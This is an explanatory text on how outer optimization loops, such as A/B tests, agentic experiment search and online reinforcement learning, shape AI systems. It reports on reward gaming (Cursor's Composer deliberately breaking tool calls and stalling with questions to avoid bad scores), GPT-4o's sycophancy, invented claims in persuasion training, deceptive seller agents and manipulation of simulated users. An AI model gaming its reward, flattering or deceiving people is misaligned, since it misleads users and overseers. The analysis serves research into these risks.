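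*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) finds the same thing in another setting. Jointly trained agents steered vehicles towards a goal and sent each other coded messages. Within a single training run, the code carried information about the goal's location, but across 25 runs no team could read another's code, and no relabelling of the symbols fixed that. The messages mixed the goal's location with the steering that the receiver needed to do. If a router is trained jointly with a retriever, its label "account details" might similarly stop describing the ticket and become an instruction to the retriever.

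A model's output can drift from the intended task even when it is written in a formal language. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) trained language models to translate planning tasks into code for a solver. The solver found a plan for 70.8% of the tasks, but only 66.3% were solved as originally stated. In the other 4.5%, the code was valid but described a different task. One known shortcut is to weaken the goal until the solver can reach it.

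Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. As with a message between components, the reward depends only on what comes after this text. They proved that training on final answers alone puts no limit on how far the text can drift from human language, whereas training on worked examples does. They then trained three small models on school mathematics in both ways and had other models guess each answer from part of the reasoning. For two of the three, the outcome-trained reasoning was harder to follow. The third could already solve many of the problems and mostly needed to learn when to stop, and its reasoning stayed about as readable as with worked examples. Models trained from the same weights and data but with different random seeds also drifted in different directions, and had more trouble following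 each other after outcome training than after training on examples.

Sullivan and Koller also proved that limiting drift limits the best achievable reward. However, their measure of drift includes the final answers, so a model that only becomes surer of correct answers counts as drifting. The theorem therefore doesn't show that high scores require unreadable reasoning. There is some practical evidence of a tradeoff, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers found that a penalty for mixing languages made its reasoning easier to read but its results worse.

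Keeping one side of an interface fixed should slow the drift toward a private code. Kimi's orchestrator had to write instructions that frozen sub-agents could follow. Wu and colleagues trained both sides but penalized them for moving away from a reference model. A support company that trains its router and drafter together could check for a private code by training the pair twice from different random seeds and then swapping the drafters. If each drafter works well with its own router and badly with the other, the router's labels carry information that staff reading them can't see.

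## Selecting deployed pipelines by business metrics

Stored tickets can't show whether customers will write back, give up or leave for a competitor, so companies also run new versions on live traffic and keep those with better business results.

### How an A/B test decides

Suppose the company rewrites the drafter's prompt so that it suggests a fix before asking for more details. A program randomly assigns each customer to the old version (the control) or the new one (the treatment). Because the assignment is random, a difference in results too large to be due to chance must come from the new prompt.

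After a few weeks, each group has 20,000 customers with one ticket each. In the control group 70.0% of tickets stay closed for seven days, and in the treatment group 71.2%. Another random split would have given a slightly different gap, so analysts put a 95% confidence interval around it:

$$(\hat p_B - \hat p_A) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{n_B}}$$

The p̂ terms are the two shares, and the n terms are the group sizes. The interval runs from 0.3 to 2.1 points. It excludes zero, so the improvement is statistically significant.

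The company also makes customer satisfaction a guardrail metric, which must not fall by more than one point. Satisfaction is 80.0% in the control group and 79.9% in the treatment group, and the interval for the difference is −0.9 to +0.7 points. The whole interval lies above −1, so the new prompt passes. If only 5,000 customers in each group had answered the survey, the same drop would have had an interval from −1.7 to +1.5, and the prompt would have failed. This is a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that a change does no serious harm. Many teams instead ignore any decline that isn't statistically significant.

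*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rule that a change should ship if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail passes. In the paper's example, the success metric is minutes of music played, and minutes of podcasts played is a guardrail, so that music can't grow at the expense of podcasts. Spotify also checks whether any metric has clearly got worse, including the share of users whose app crashes, and whether the traffic split matches the plan, since a mismatch suggests a faulty experiment. These rules protect only the quantities that someone has listed.

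### Why a series of tests is a search

*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) treats a company's whole programme of A/B tests as one optimization problem. The company decides how to divide a limited pool of users among its ideas, then ships the set of ideas with the highest expected total gain. Past programmes, including three at Netflix, suggest that the effects of ideas usually centre on about zero.

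Selection produces gains even then. If the true effects Δ follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and the company measures each one perfectly and ships only those that help, the average gain per idea is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\Delta, 0)] = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\tau$$

With τ at 0.1 points, 100 tests add about 4 points, assuming the effects add up. If the noise in each test is as large as τ, they still add about 2.8 points. The team could misunderstand why each change works and still end up with a product shaped to the metric.

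A long series of tests is therefore a search, even if a person makes each decision, as at Nubank. Each new version starts from the last winner, and the metric determines whether the team keeps it. People can slow the search and veto changes that look underhand, but a team that always follows the metric adds little besides ideas. Sudijono and colleagues conclude that, if testing cost nothing, companies should test many more ideas, give each one fewer users, and accept weaker evidence than the customary 5% significance level requires. That would make the search broader and faster.

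At Kuaishou, *A/B Agent* makes the search explicit by storing successive live tests as a tree. Each node is a tested version, its children are modifications of it, and its siblings are alternatives. The agent scores each node v by

$$U(v) = \sum_{j \in \text{core}} w_j\,\Delta_j \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k \in \text{guard}} w_k \max(0, -\Delta_k)$$

where the Δ terms are changes in the core and guardrail metrics, scaled down when the evidence is weak, and λ sets the penalty for harming a guardrail. On promising branches the agent tunes parameters further, and when a branch stalls it looks for a different strategy. In a live e-commerce feed this raised cart sales by 4.8%, with gains on every guardrail as well. But a large enough gain in sales could outweigh a guardrail loss in this formula, which Spotify's rule would not allow.

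### YouTube's self-evolving recommender

YouTube has automated most of the loop. Its ranking model orders the videos on the watch page by estimating the long-term value of each ordering, as defined by a reward computed from viewers' behaviour. Wang and colleagues built two agents on Google's Gemini models to improve the ranking model.

The fast agent runs every five minutes to propose new candidates, start training jobs or score the results. As an optimizer specialist, it changes the algorithm that trains the ranking model. As an architecture specialist, it rewrites parts of the neural network. It scores both kinds of change by the model's prediction error on stored data. It also rewrites the reward as a reward specialist, and those changes need a different score.

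The slow agent runs once a day. It ranks the candidates by predicted performance with real users, puts the top few into live A/B tests, and collects business metrics that can take days or weeks to arrive. It also ends the tests of candidates that have dropped out of the top group.

Both agents share an experiment journal that records every configuration with its offline score and any live results. The journal helps the fast agent avoid changes that look good offline but have failed with users. In an experiment on training algorithms, removing this history hurt the agent's performance more than any other change Wang and colleagues tried, including switching to a smaller language model. The agent also needed an instruction to balance exploration, exploitation and innovation. Without it, the agent proposed tiny adjustments, such as trying a learning rate of 0.1 and then 0.11.

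The table shows the live results with 95% intervals. The first seven changes ran on one part of YouTube and the last two on another.

| Change | Metric for all of YouTube | Metric for that part of YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| New training algorithm (RMSprop) | +0.06% [+0.03, +0.09] | +0.12% [+0.05, +0.19] |
| Training made 4 times faster | −0.01% [−0.05, +0.03] | +0.06% [−0.02, +0.13] |
| Training made a further 2 times faster | +0.01% [−0.03, +0.05] | +0.09% [+0.04, +0.15] |
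| Gated network design | +0.06% [+0.02, +0.11] | +0.14% [+0.08, +0.21] |
| Refinement of the gates | −0.02% [−0.05, +0.01] | +0.12% [+0.05, +0.19] |
| New reward | +0.05% [+0.02, +0.08] | +0.17% [+0.13, +0.22] |
| Tuning of the reward's numbers | +0.05% [+0.01, +0.08] | +0.21% [+0.13, +0.29] |
| New training algorithm (FTRL) | +0.03% [+0.01, +0.05] | +0.16% [+0.06, +0.26] |
| Wide-and-deep network design | +0.08% [+0.04, +0.13] | +1.10% [+0.98, +1.22] |

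The gains are small but normal for a mature product with billions of users. On average, they were larger than those from 64% of engineers' manual launches in the previous six months on the YouTube-wide metric, and 73% on the local one. The refined gates helped their own part of the site but produced no detectable gain for YouTube as a whole, perhaps because they drew viewers from other parts.

Speed is the larger difference. The agents run about 100 experiments a week, presumably including runs that never reach live users, while engineers run 1 to 10. The language models cost about $20,000 over six months.

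### An agent that rewrites the reward

The reward specialist agent searches user logs for patterns, such as shared videos having longer watch times, and edits the code that computes the ranking model's training signal. To compare two rewards, it checks how well each newly trained model's predictions match desirable behaviour, such as long watches. It can't compare them by prediction error, because a model that predicts only clicks has an easier task, and so makes smaller errors, than one that must predict both clicks and satisfaction.

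The winning edit multiplied the old reward by a new factor for whether the viewer is actively engaging with the site. Later the agent tuned four numbers in the reward using only live results. The tuning took two weeks, after engineers had tried for months without finding settings that improved both metrics. Of the seven changes in that part of YouTube, these two reward changes brought the largest local gains.

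The support desk's router always trains on the labels staff assigned. At YouTube, however, an agent rewrites the reward that the ranking model learns to maximize, and the rewrites are selected by business metrics. The ranking model is a reinforcement learner that already takes long-term results into account, so a new reward gives it a new objective. No engineer chose that objective, but people can read it because it is a short expression in code.

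Whether anyone reads the reward depends on the review. According to Wang and colleagues, engineers need only supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. An engineer who looked only at the metrics would see a gain but not the reward that produced it. The guardrail is a line in the slow agent's prompt telling it to maintain system safety by keeping a certain metric from rising more than 1%. A language model can misjudge such an instruction, so the final human review has to catch violations the prompt doesn't prevent. Other systems use firmer limits. In its survey of the field, *AutoLR* (2026) describes PILOT, which leaves statistical decisions and permission checks to fixed programs. *AutoLR* also studies what goes wrong when a candidate accepted offline becomes the baseline for later experiments. A lucky result could then distort every later comparison.

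Meta's engineers controlled more of the objective. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents that worked for 31 days on the model that ranks search suggestions. The agents tried 1,097 changes and kept 325, and the final model raised the number of searches by 0.23% (±0.15) in a live test. Engineers set the offline score. They first used accuracy at predicting clicks, but this gave too much credit for easy cases in which people were heading to a known page anyway, and the gains didn't reliably carry over to live users. They switched to a mix that put 70% of the weight on what people did after clicking.

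Even so, Meta's agents changed part of what the model was learning. Their two most valuable edits changed how training treated examples where people didn't engage and how much weight it gave to later engagement. Engineers controlled the score used to judge the model, but not every target it trained on. The new model also took longer to display its results, which broke a guardrail, and Meta accepted the delay in exchange for the extra searches. Li and colleagues point out that an agent working only on quality won't raise such tradeoffs on its own.

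*AgentX* (2026) removes another fixed part. It generates, tests and learns from live recommendation experiments, then uses the records to revise its own agents.

### The GPT-4o update

Selection by user response can also change how an assistant treats people. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

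OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the increase in sycophancy partly to training. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

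*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. In A/B tests, a version called HH did best: users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. The tests favoured a model that had learned to please people instead of correcting it, because they too measured whether people were pleased.

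The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH felt off and was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its managers had to weigh a few people's impressions against good metrics, and they chose to release HH. Some users complained of absurd flattery almost immediately, and OpenAI returned to the March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic.

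Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases, though the reporters link the wider pattern to a series of updates that increased usage. Return visits, like retention, can rise because users become dependent on the product as well as because they find it useful.

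OpenAI has since said it will block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and has added sycophancy tests to its release process. But the commercial pressure continued. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less flattering, but by October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Users can also resist the removal of a behaviour that the company has judged harmful. When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, and that some were protesting.

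### Training on users' reactions

A company can also train a model directly on what users do. The coding tool Cursor does this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

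$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs at most two hours to release a new version and collect user reactions for the next training step. Training on this outcome metric produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

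Cursor applies the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks, and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports A/B tests in which Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, and the failure never counted. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor began counting broken calls as failures. It also changed the reward for edits when its monitoring showed the editing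 rate falling.

Both tricks arise for the same reason as Tab's restraint. If trying has a negative expected reward and doing nothing earns zero, the model learns to do nothing. This is useful for unrequested suggestions but harmful when someone has asked for a task to be done.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more likely to be caught in live use than on a benchmark, because users who want working code will complain. That is reasonable for coding, where a programmer can usually see that an edit failed. The argument is weaker when users enjoy the fault. Many people who liked HH's flattery, for example, had no reason to report it.

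Cursor also uses data from live users to select changes to the harness around its models. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe A/B tests that measure how much of the agent's code users keep and use a language model to judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied. They describe most of their progress as "obsessively stacking small optimizations". The weights and the harness can therefore drift together towards producing the same user responses.

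### Experiments on competing for audiences

Company reports can't show how the same model would have turned out without pressure to win users over. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates, or social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two messages on each subject.

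El and Zou trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what audience members thought of each message. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked 1,024 new cases in each field for misbehaviour. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before training and after training with the second method.

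| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

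Misbehaviour rose in nine of the ten comparisons; the exception was Llama's disinformation in posts, which fell. The trained models also won more often than the originals in head-to-head contests, by up to 7.5 points above an even split. In a separate check, real people chose the trained Llama's pitches over the original's 520 times out of 925, which confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive.

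The abstract's percentages make the effect look larger than it is. A 40% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation means about 13 pitches in 1,024 instead of 9. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain raised deception by 5.7%. The most worrying result is that disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled as its win rate rose by 7.5 points.

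Stronger training produced a much larger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A small model playing the prosecutor had three rounds to convince a larger model playing a juror. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify invented claims. The reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt.

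After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the models raised a sceptical juror's belief by 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.49 (Qwen3-4B) and 0.37 (Qwen3-8B) before training. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more claims in two settings they hadn't trained on, selling houses and giving nutrition advice. El and Zou trained for a single pass over the winning messages, which probably explains much of the difference in the size of the effects.

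Wei and colleagues also examined why dishonesty spread. In 8,800 trials, misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror to change their mind were among the tactics most strongly associated with success. Logical argument was also associated with success, but the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest ways of winning. As training went on, the models got worse at recognizing that claims they had invented were false, even when asked outside the role of prosecutor. The best remedy combined instructions on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Training the models to detect invented claims wasn't enough alone.

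Some evidence suggests that optimizing for business outcomes doesn't always increase deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning towards a business goal raised the rate of deception by 2 points, which was not statistically significant. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that competed for contracts lied more when they had explicit permission, but didn't win more often. Selection should favour lying only where it improves the metric used to select. Agents may also deceive through the terms they offer rather than their wording. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that models trained only to get good deals kept their language bland while making offers beyond the price at which the other side should have walked away.

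Competition can have this effect without any training. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set up markets in which ten real data tools for Amazon, and ten for Instagram, competed for buyers, which were other AI agents. Each tool had a seller agent whose only instruction was to get it selected more often. Every round, the seller saw which descriptions had attracted buyers and could rewrite its own. The researchers had already run every tool on every target, so they knew which claims were false.

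Sellers running on each of the five commercial models claimed more and more features, including some that their tools usually failed to deliver. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the final Amazon descriptions averaged 4.7 claims that the seller's own evidence contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 for any other model. The Gemini sellers also copied one another until their descriptions looked alike, and buyers' success on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, roughly the rate from picking tools at random. With the other four models, buyers still chose capable tools and succeeded about as often as before.

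## Long-term incentives that only the outer loop can see

Each component of the support desk handles one request at a time, while the company may compare whole versions over weeks. Suppose one drafter prompt gives tiresome replies to complicated questions. At first the score falls, because irritated customers reopen their tickets. After a month many of them have stopped writing, so the remaining tickets are easier and a larger share stays closed. Training a drafter on one ticket at a time would not reward driving these customers away, but an outer loop that compares monthly results could keep the prompt.

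Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran the most direct early test of whether an outer loop brings out behaviour like this. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that a system causes in its own inputs. The system may change who uses it, as in the example above, or how the same people respond, as when customers learn that reopening a ticket is useless. Some of these shifts are welcome, such as a good collision alarm making near-collisions rarer in its own data.

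An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. A hidden incentive is present but not revealed. Machine-learning researchers routinely hide incentives, for example by keeping test data away from a model that could score better by memorizing it. However, changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the scoring method stays the same.

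Research on performative prediction also deals with predictions that change what they predict, as when a credit-scoring model leads customers to rearrange their finances. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the field aims to find models that work well on the data they bring about. A model could meet that aim by making people more predictable, which is the kind of success Krueger and colleagues wanted to prevent.

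### Playing against one's past self

A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive just because the behaviour is hard to learn. Krueger and colleagues therefore built very simple tests, in which a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent's opponent is its own previous move:

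$$R_t = \mathbf{1}[a_{t-1} = \text{cooperate}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_t = \text{cooperate}] - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Each bracketed term is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, which gives four payoffs.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 1/2 more reward now than cooperating, but it lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that cooperates with probability q averages (q − 1)/2 per step, so constant cooperation averages 0 and constant defection averages −1/2.

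The agent learns by policy gradient with a discount factor of zero, so later rewards don't count. Such a learner should defect, and an agent that cooperates fails the test because it is acting for future rewards. Agents trained this way with no outer loop almost always defected.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. After each interval of a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the best-scoring 20% and slightly changes the learning rates. Each learner's score was its reward on the last step of the interval. The inner learning rule still gave no weight to the future, but the learners now often cooperated.

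Cooperation was more common with larger populations (the sizes tested were 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and with shorter intervals. A large population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy them.

A prediction task gave similar results. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying on the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step but removes the first number's variance from the next step's error. Ordinary training kept guesses for the second number near zero, but population-based training with large populations pushed them up.

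### Two ways the incentive gets through

The simpler explanation is that the outer loop scores a longer stretch of time than the inner one. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used policy gradients to raise total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

Population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, so another mechanism must also contribute. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is probably receiving the benefit now. Selecting for high reward at one moment therefore tends to select learners that cooperated earlier.

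Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five cooperating learners and no inner loop. If learner A switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 and the others earn 0, so the outer loop replaces learner B with a copy of A. On the next step, B earns 1/2 because the previous move in its own game was cooperative, while A earns −1/2. The outer loop then replaces A with a copy of B, which changes nothing because both defect. After that, both defectors earn −1/2 and the cooperators earn 0, so the outer loop replaces the defectors with copies of cooperators until defection dies out.

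This correlation can also mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With the discount factor again at zero, 10 of 30 Q-learning agents came to cooperate most of the time, because their estimates mixed each action's effect with the circumstances in which they usually took it. But this required a contrived start, with one planted memory of a bad defection and a first step that followed cooperation. Without these, every agent learned to defect.

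### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network chooses the top article by predicting what each reader will click. Readers return more often when the top article interests them, and seeing a topic at the top always increases their interest in it. The recommender therefore changes its own inputs under any training method. The experiment compared the size of this change with and without population-based training, in which the outer loop selected among 20 learners for accuracy every ten steps.

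With population-based training, accuracy rose faster. The mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and their interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

A better recommender might change its readers more just because it learns faster, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at equal accuracy. Learners under population-based training caused larger shifts than ordinary learners above 60% accuracy and smaller shifts below it. Apparently only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. The pattern also required the simulation to start with a roughly even mix of readers and to have a readership that changed faster than individual interests. The result shows that selection for accuracy can increase a shift, but not how large the effect would be on a real site.

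### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, a remedy that moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit then goes to the next learner to arrive. Defecting still gives 1/2 more reward immediately and now harms a rival, so the outer loop copies defectors. In both simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training, although with ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

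Swapping made no significant difference to the shifts in the recommender under population-based training, and it made ordinary learners learn worse. The method assumes that the same behaviour is best in every copy, which is true in the prisoner's dilemma because every copy has the same payoffs. The simulated news sites began with identical readers, but the readers' tastes diverged, so swapping moved a recommender suited to one site's readers to a site whose readers had different tastes. Real user groups would differ in the same way.

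Shortening the period that a learner optimizes over is a more general remedy, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that it helps only partly. The paper also compares eight definitions of what an AI system should aim for when it can change people's preferences, and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious.

### From small learners to pipelines

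A version of the support pipeline can benefit from changing its own inputs only if it affects later tickets and the score covers those tickets. Many outer loops don't meet these conditions.

| Outer loop | Can a version change the tickets it gets later? | Long-term incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or harness search on stored tickets | No, the tickets are fixed | Absent |
| Live test that assigns each ticket at random | Yes, but its rivals get those tickets too | Present but mostly hidden |
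| Live test that assigns each customer at random | Yes, and it gets the same customers back | Present, and open to selection if the test lasts long enough |

Assigning individual tickets at random works like context swapping. If one version drives away customers with hard questions, the other version's tickets become easier too, so the test shows little difference. The same protection keeps the company from telling whether a version teaches customers to solve their own problems. Effects within the seven-day window are still visible, because a reply that discourages a customer from reopening a ticket is credited to the version that wrote it.

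Copying is a strong form of outer optimization because it passes on learned weights as well as settings. Live selection does much the same when the whole winning version is shipped. The blog post *Non-myopia stories* describes a hypothetical in which 100 stamp-collecting models learn every ten days, and every 50 days an outer loop replaces the worst half with copies of the best half. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that repeated retraining and tuning may push recommenders with short-term objectives towards long-term manipulation.

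The effect is harder to get in a real pipeline for two reasons. In the prisoner's dilemma the benefit came one step later, whereas tiresome replies may take months to reduce the number of hard tickets, longer than many live tests last. A company that tests ten versions also has a small population compared with these experiments. The small population may matter less now that language models write the candidates. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, a cooperative learner had to arise by chance, but a coding agent with access to a log of past customers might propose a long-term strategy directly.

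### Evidence from language models

Researchers have now applied population-based training to language models, but in a form that can't test this question. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of a small model in parallel, sometimes replacing the weights of weaker copies with those of stronger ones. When training on logic puzzles began with badly chosen settings, the population averaged 76.4% on held-out puzzles, compared with 40.9% for eight copies trained separately. The outer loop selected on a fixed set of validation tasks, so no learner could make its own later tasks easier.

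The incentive could appear if each round of training used conversations that earlier versions of the model had written. The post *ai mistake seeding* speculates, without reporting an experiment, that an outer loop might then favour models that plant easy mistakes, since later versions would earn reward for correcting them.

Other work shows that, even without an outer loop, models can learn to influence people for later reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then chose whether to do it and rated the rest of the conversation. Users who made the harmful choice enjoyed it and rated the model higher. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users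 made that choice much more often. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. But in another setting, with therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the users who rewarded this, even when they were only 2% of users, and behaved well with the others.

In those conversations the benefit arrived within minutes. The closest current test over days comes from the maker of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict, from each reply, 39 later behaviours of real users, including whether they came back within a set number of days. They used its predictions to choose between candidate replies in conversations with simulated users. The table shows how much each selection method raised the predicted chance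 that a user would return.

| Basis for choosing replies | Change in predicted return (points) |
|---|---|
| Predicted return alone | +0.78 |
| Predicted agreement with the chatbot alone | +1.47 |
| 26 behaviours, including return | +1.54 |

Return alone was a weak guide because the candidate replies barely differed in how likely they made it. Agreement is easier to influence with a single reply, and raising it brought nearly the full gain. But the simulated users also wrote shorter messages, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as people disclosing less. A long-term goal can therefore shape a component through a short-term signal that predicts it, and some of those signals reward flattery.

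Zhu and colleagues then trained a model on preferences based on the 26 behaviours and ran a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who returned after seven days rose by 2.6 points. Users also expressed more insight and positive feeling, and agreed with the chatbot more. The live test didn't include versions trained on return or agreement alone, so it can't show which signals produced the gain.

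The incentive was visible from the start in this case, because the designers had put users' return in the objective. Recommendation companies do the same. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) chooses training rewards linked to long-term retention, after finding that people come back sooner after longer sessions. Its data are observational, so they don't show that longer sessions cause people to come back sooner.

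Researchers also train language agents across several attempts at a task to make them explore. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), this improved performance over ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on the puzzle game Sokoban and 19% on a simulated shopping task. *MAGE* (2026) uses separate discount factors for rewards within an attempt and across attempts, so designers can choose how much weight training gives to later attempts. Setting the second factor to zero would make training ignore later attempts, at least in the formula.

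An agent with a memory carries information from past requests into later ones, even when its weights are frozen. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gave agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance records of earlier actions and the feedback on them. Some of the agents then pursued good feedback at the expense of the task. Because memory links requests that otherwise look separate, an outer loop that scores weeks of use can select for what the agent stores.

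## Measuring how much pressure a search exerts

An outer loop can exploit an incentive, long-term or not, only if it searches hard enough to find the rewarded behaviour. Researchers measure this search pressure in bits, as a divergence from a starting point, or as the amount of information the search has taken from its evaluation data. These measures can give very different results for the same search.

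### Bits

Suppose the support company writes 50 versions of the drafter's prompt, scores each on stored tickets and keeps the best. If the 50 are random draws from the prompts the company might have written, the winner should rank in about the top 1/50 of those prompts. Each halving of the possibilities counts as one bit, so reaching the top 1/n takes log₂ n bits, or about 5.6 bits for 50 candidates. Going from 50 candidates to 100 adds one bit, as does going from one candidate to two.

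The bit count is relative to the source of the candidates. If the 50 prompts differ only in punctuation, choosing the best still takes 5.6 bits, but customers will hardly notice the difference. The count also doesn't indicate whether the score is a good metric.

### Divergence from the starting point

Divergence measures how far a search has moved a system's behaviour. The usual version is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

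$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where Q is the distribution of outputs before the search and P the distribution after it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits.

For best-of-n selection, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, the divergence has a simple form. Rank every possible candidate from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A random draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, while the best of n draws has density nvⁿ⁻¹ at rank v. Putting these into the definition gives

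$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n v^{n-1} \ln\left(n v^{n-1}\right) dv = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is an upper limit if several candidates can tie or repeat. For n = 50 it comes to 2.9 nats (about 4.2 bits). That is lower than 5.6 bits because all 50 draws miss the top 2% of candidates 36% of the time.

The measured pressure depends on whether the company looks at the distribution of replies or of prompts. If it drafts 50 replies to every ticket and sends the best, it applies up to 4.2 bits of pressure per ticket. Picking one of 50 prompts applies up to 4.2 bits only once, to the choice of prompt, and the resulting change in the replies may be much larger or smaller.

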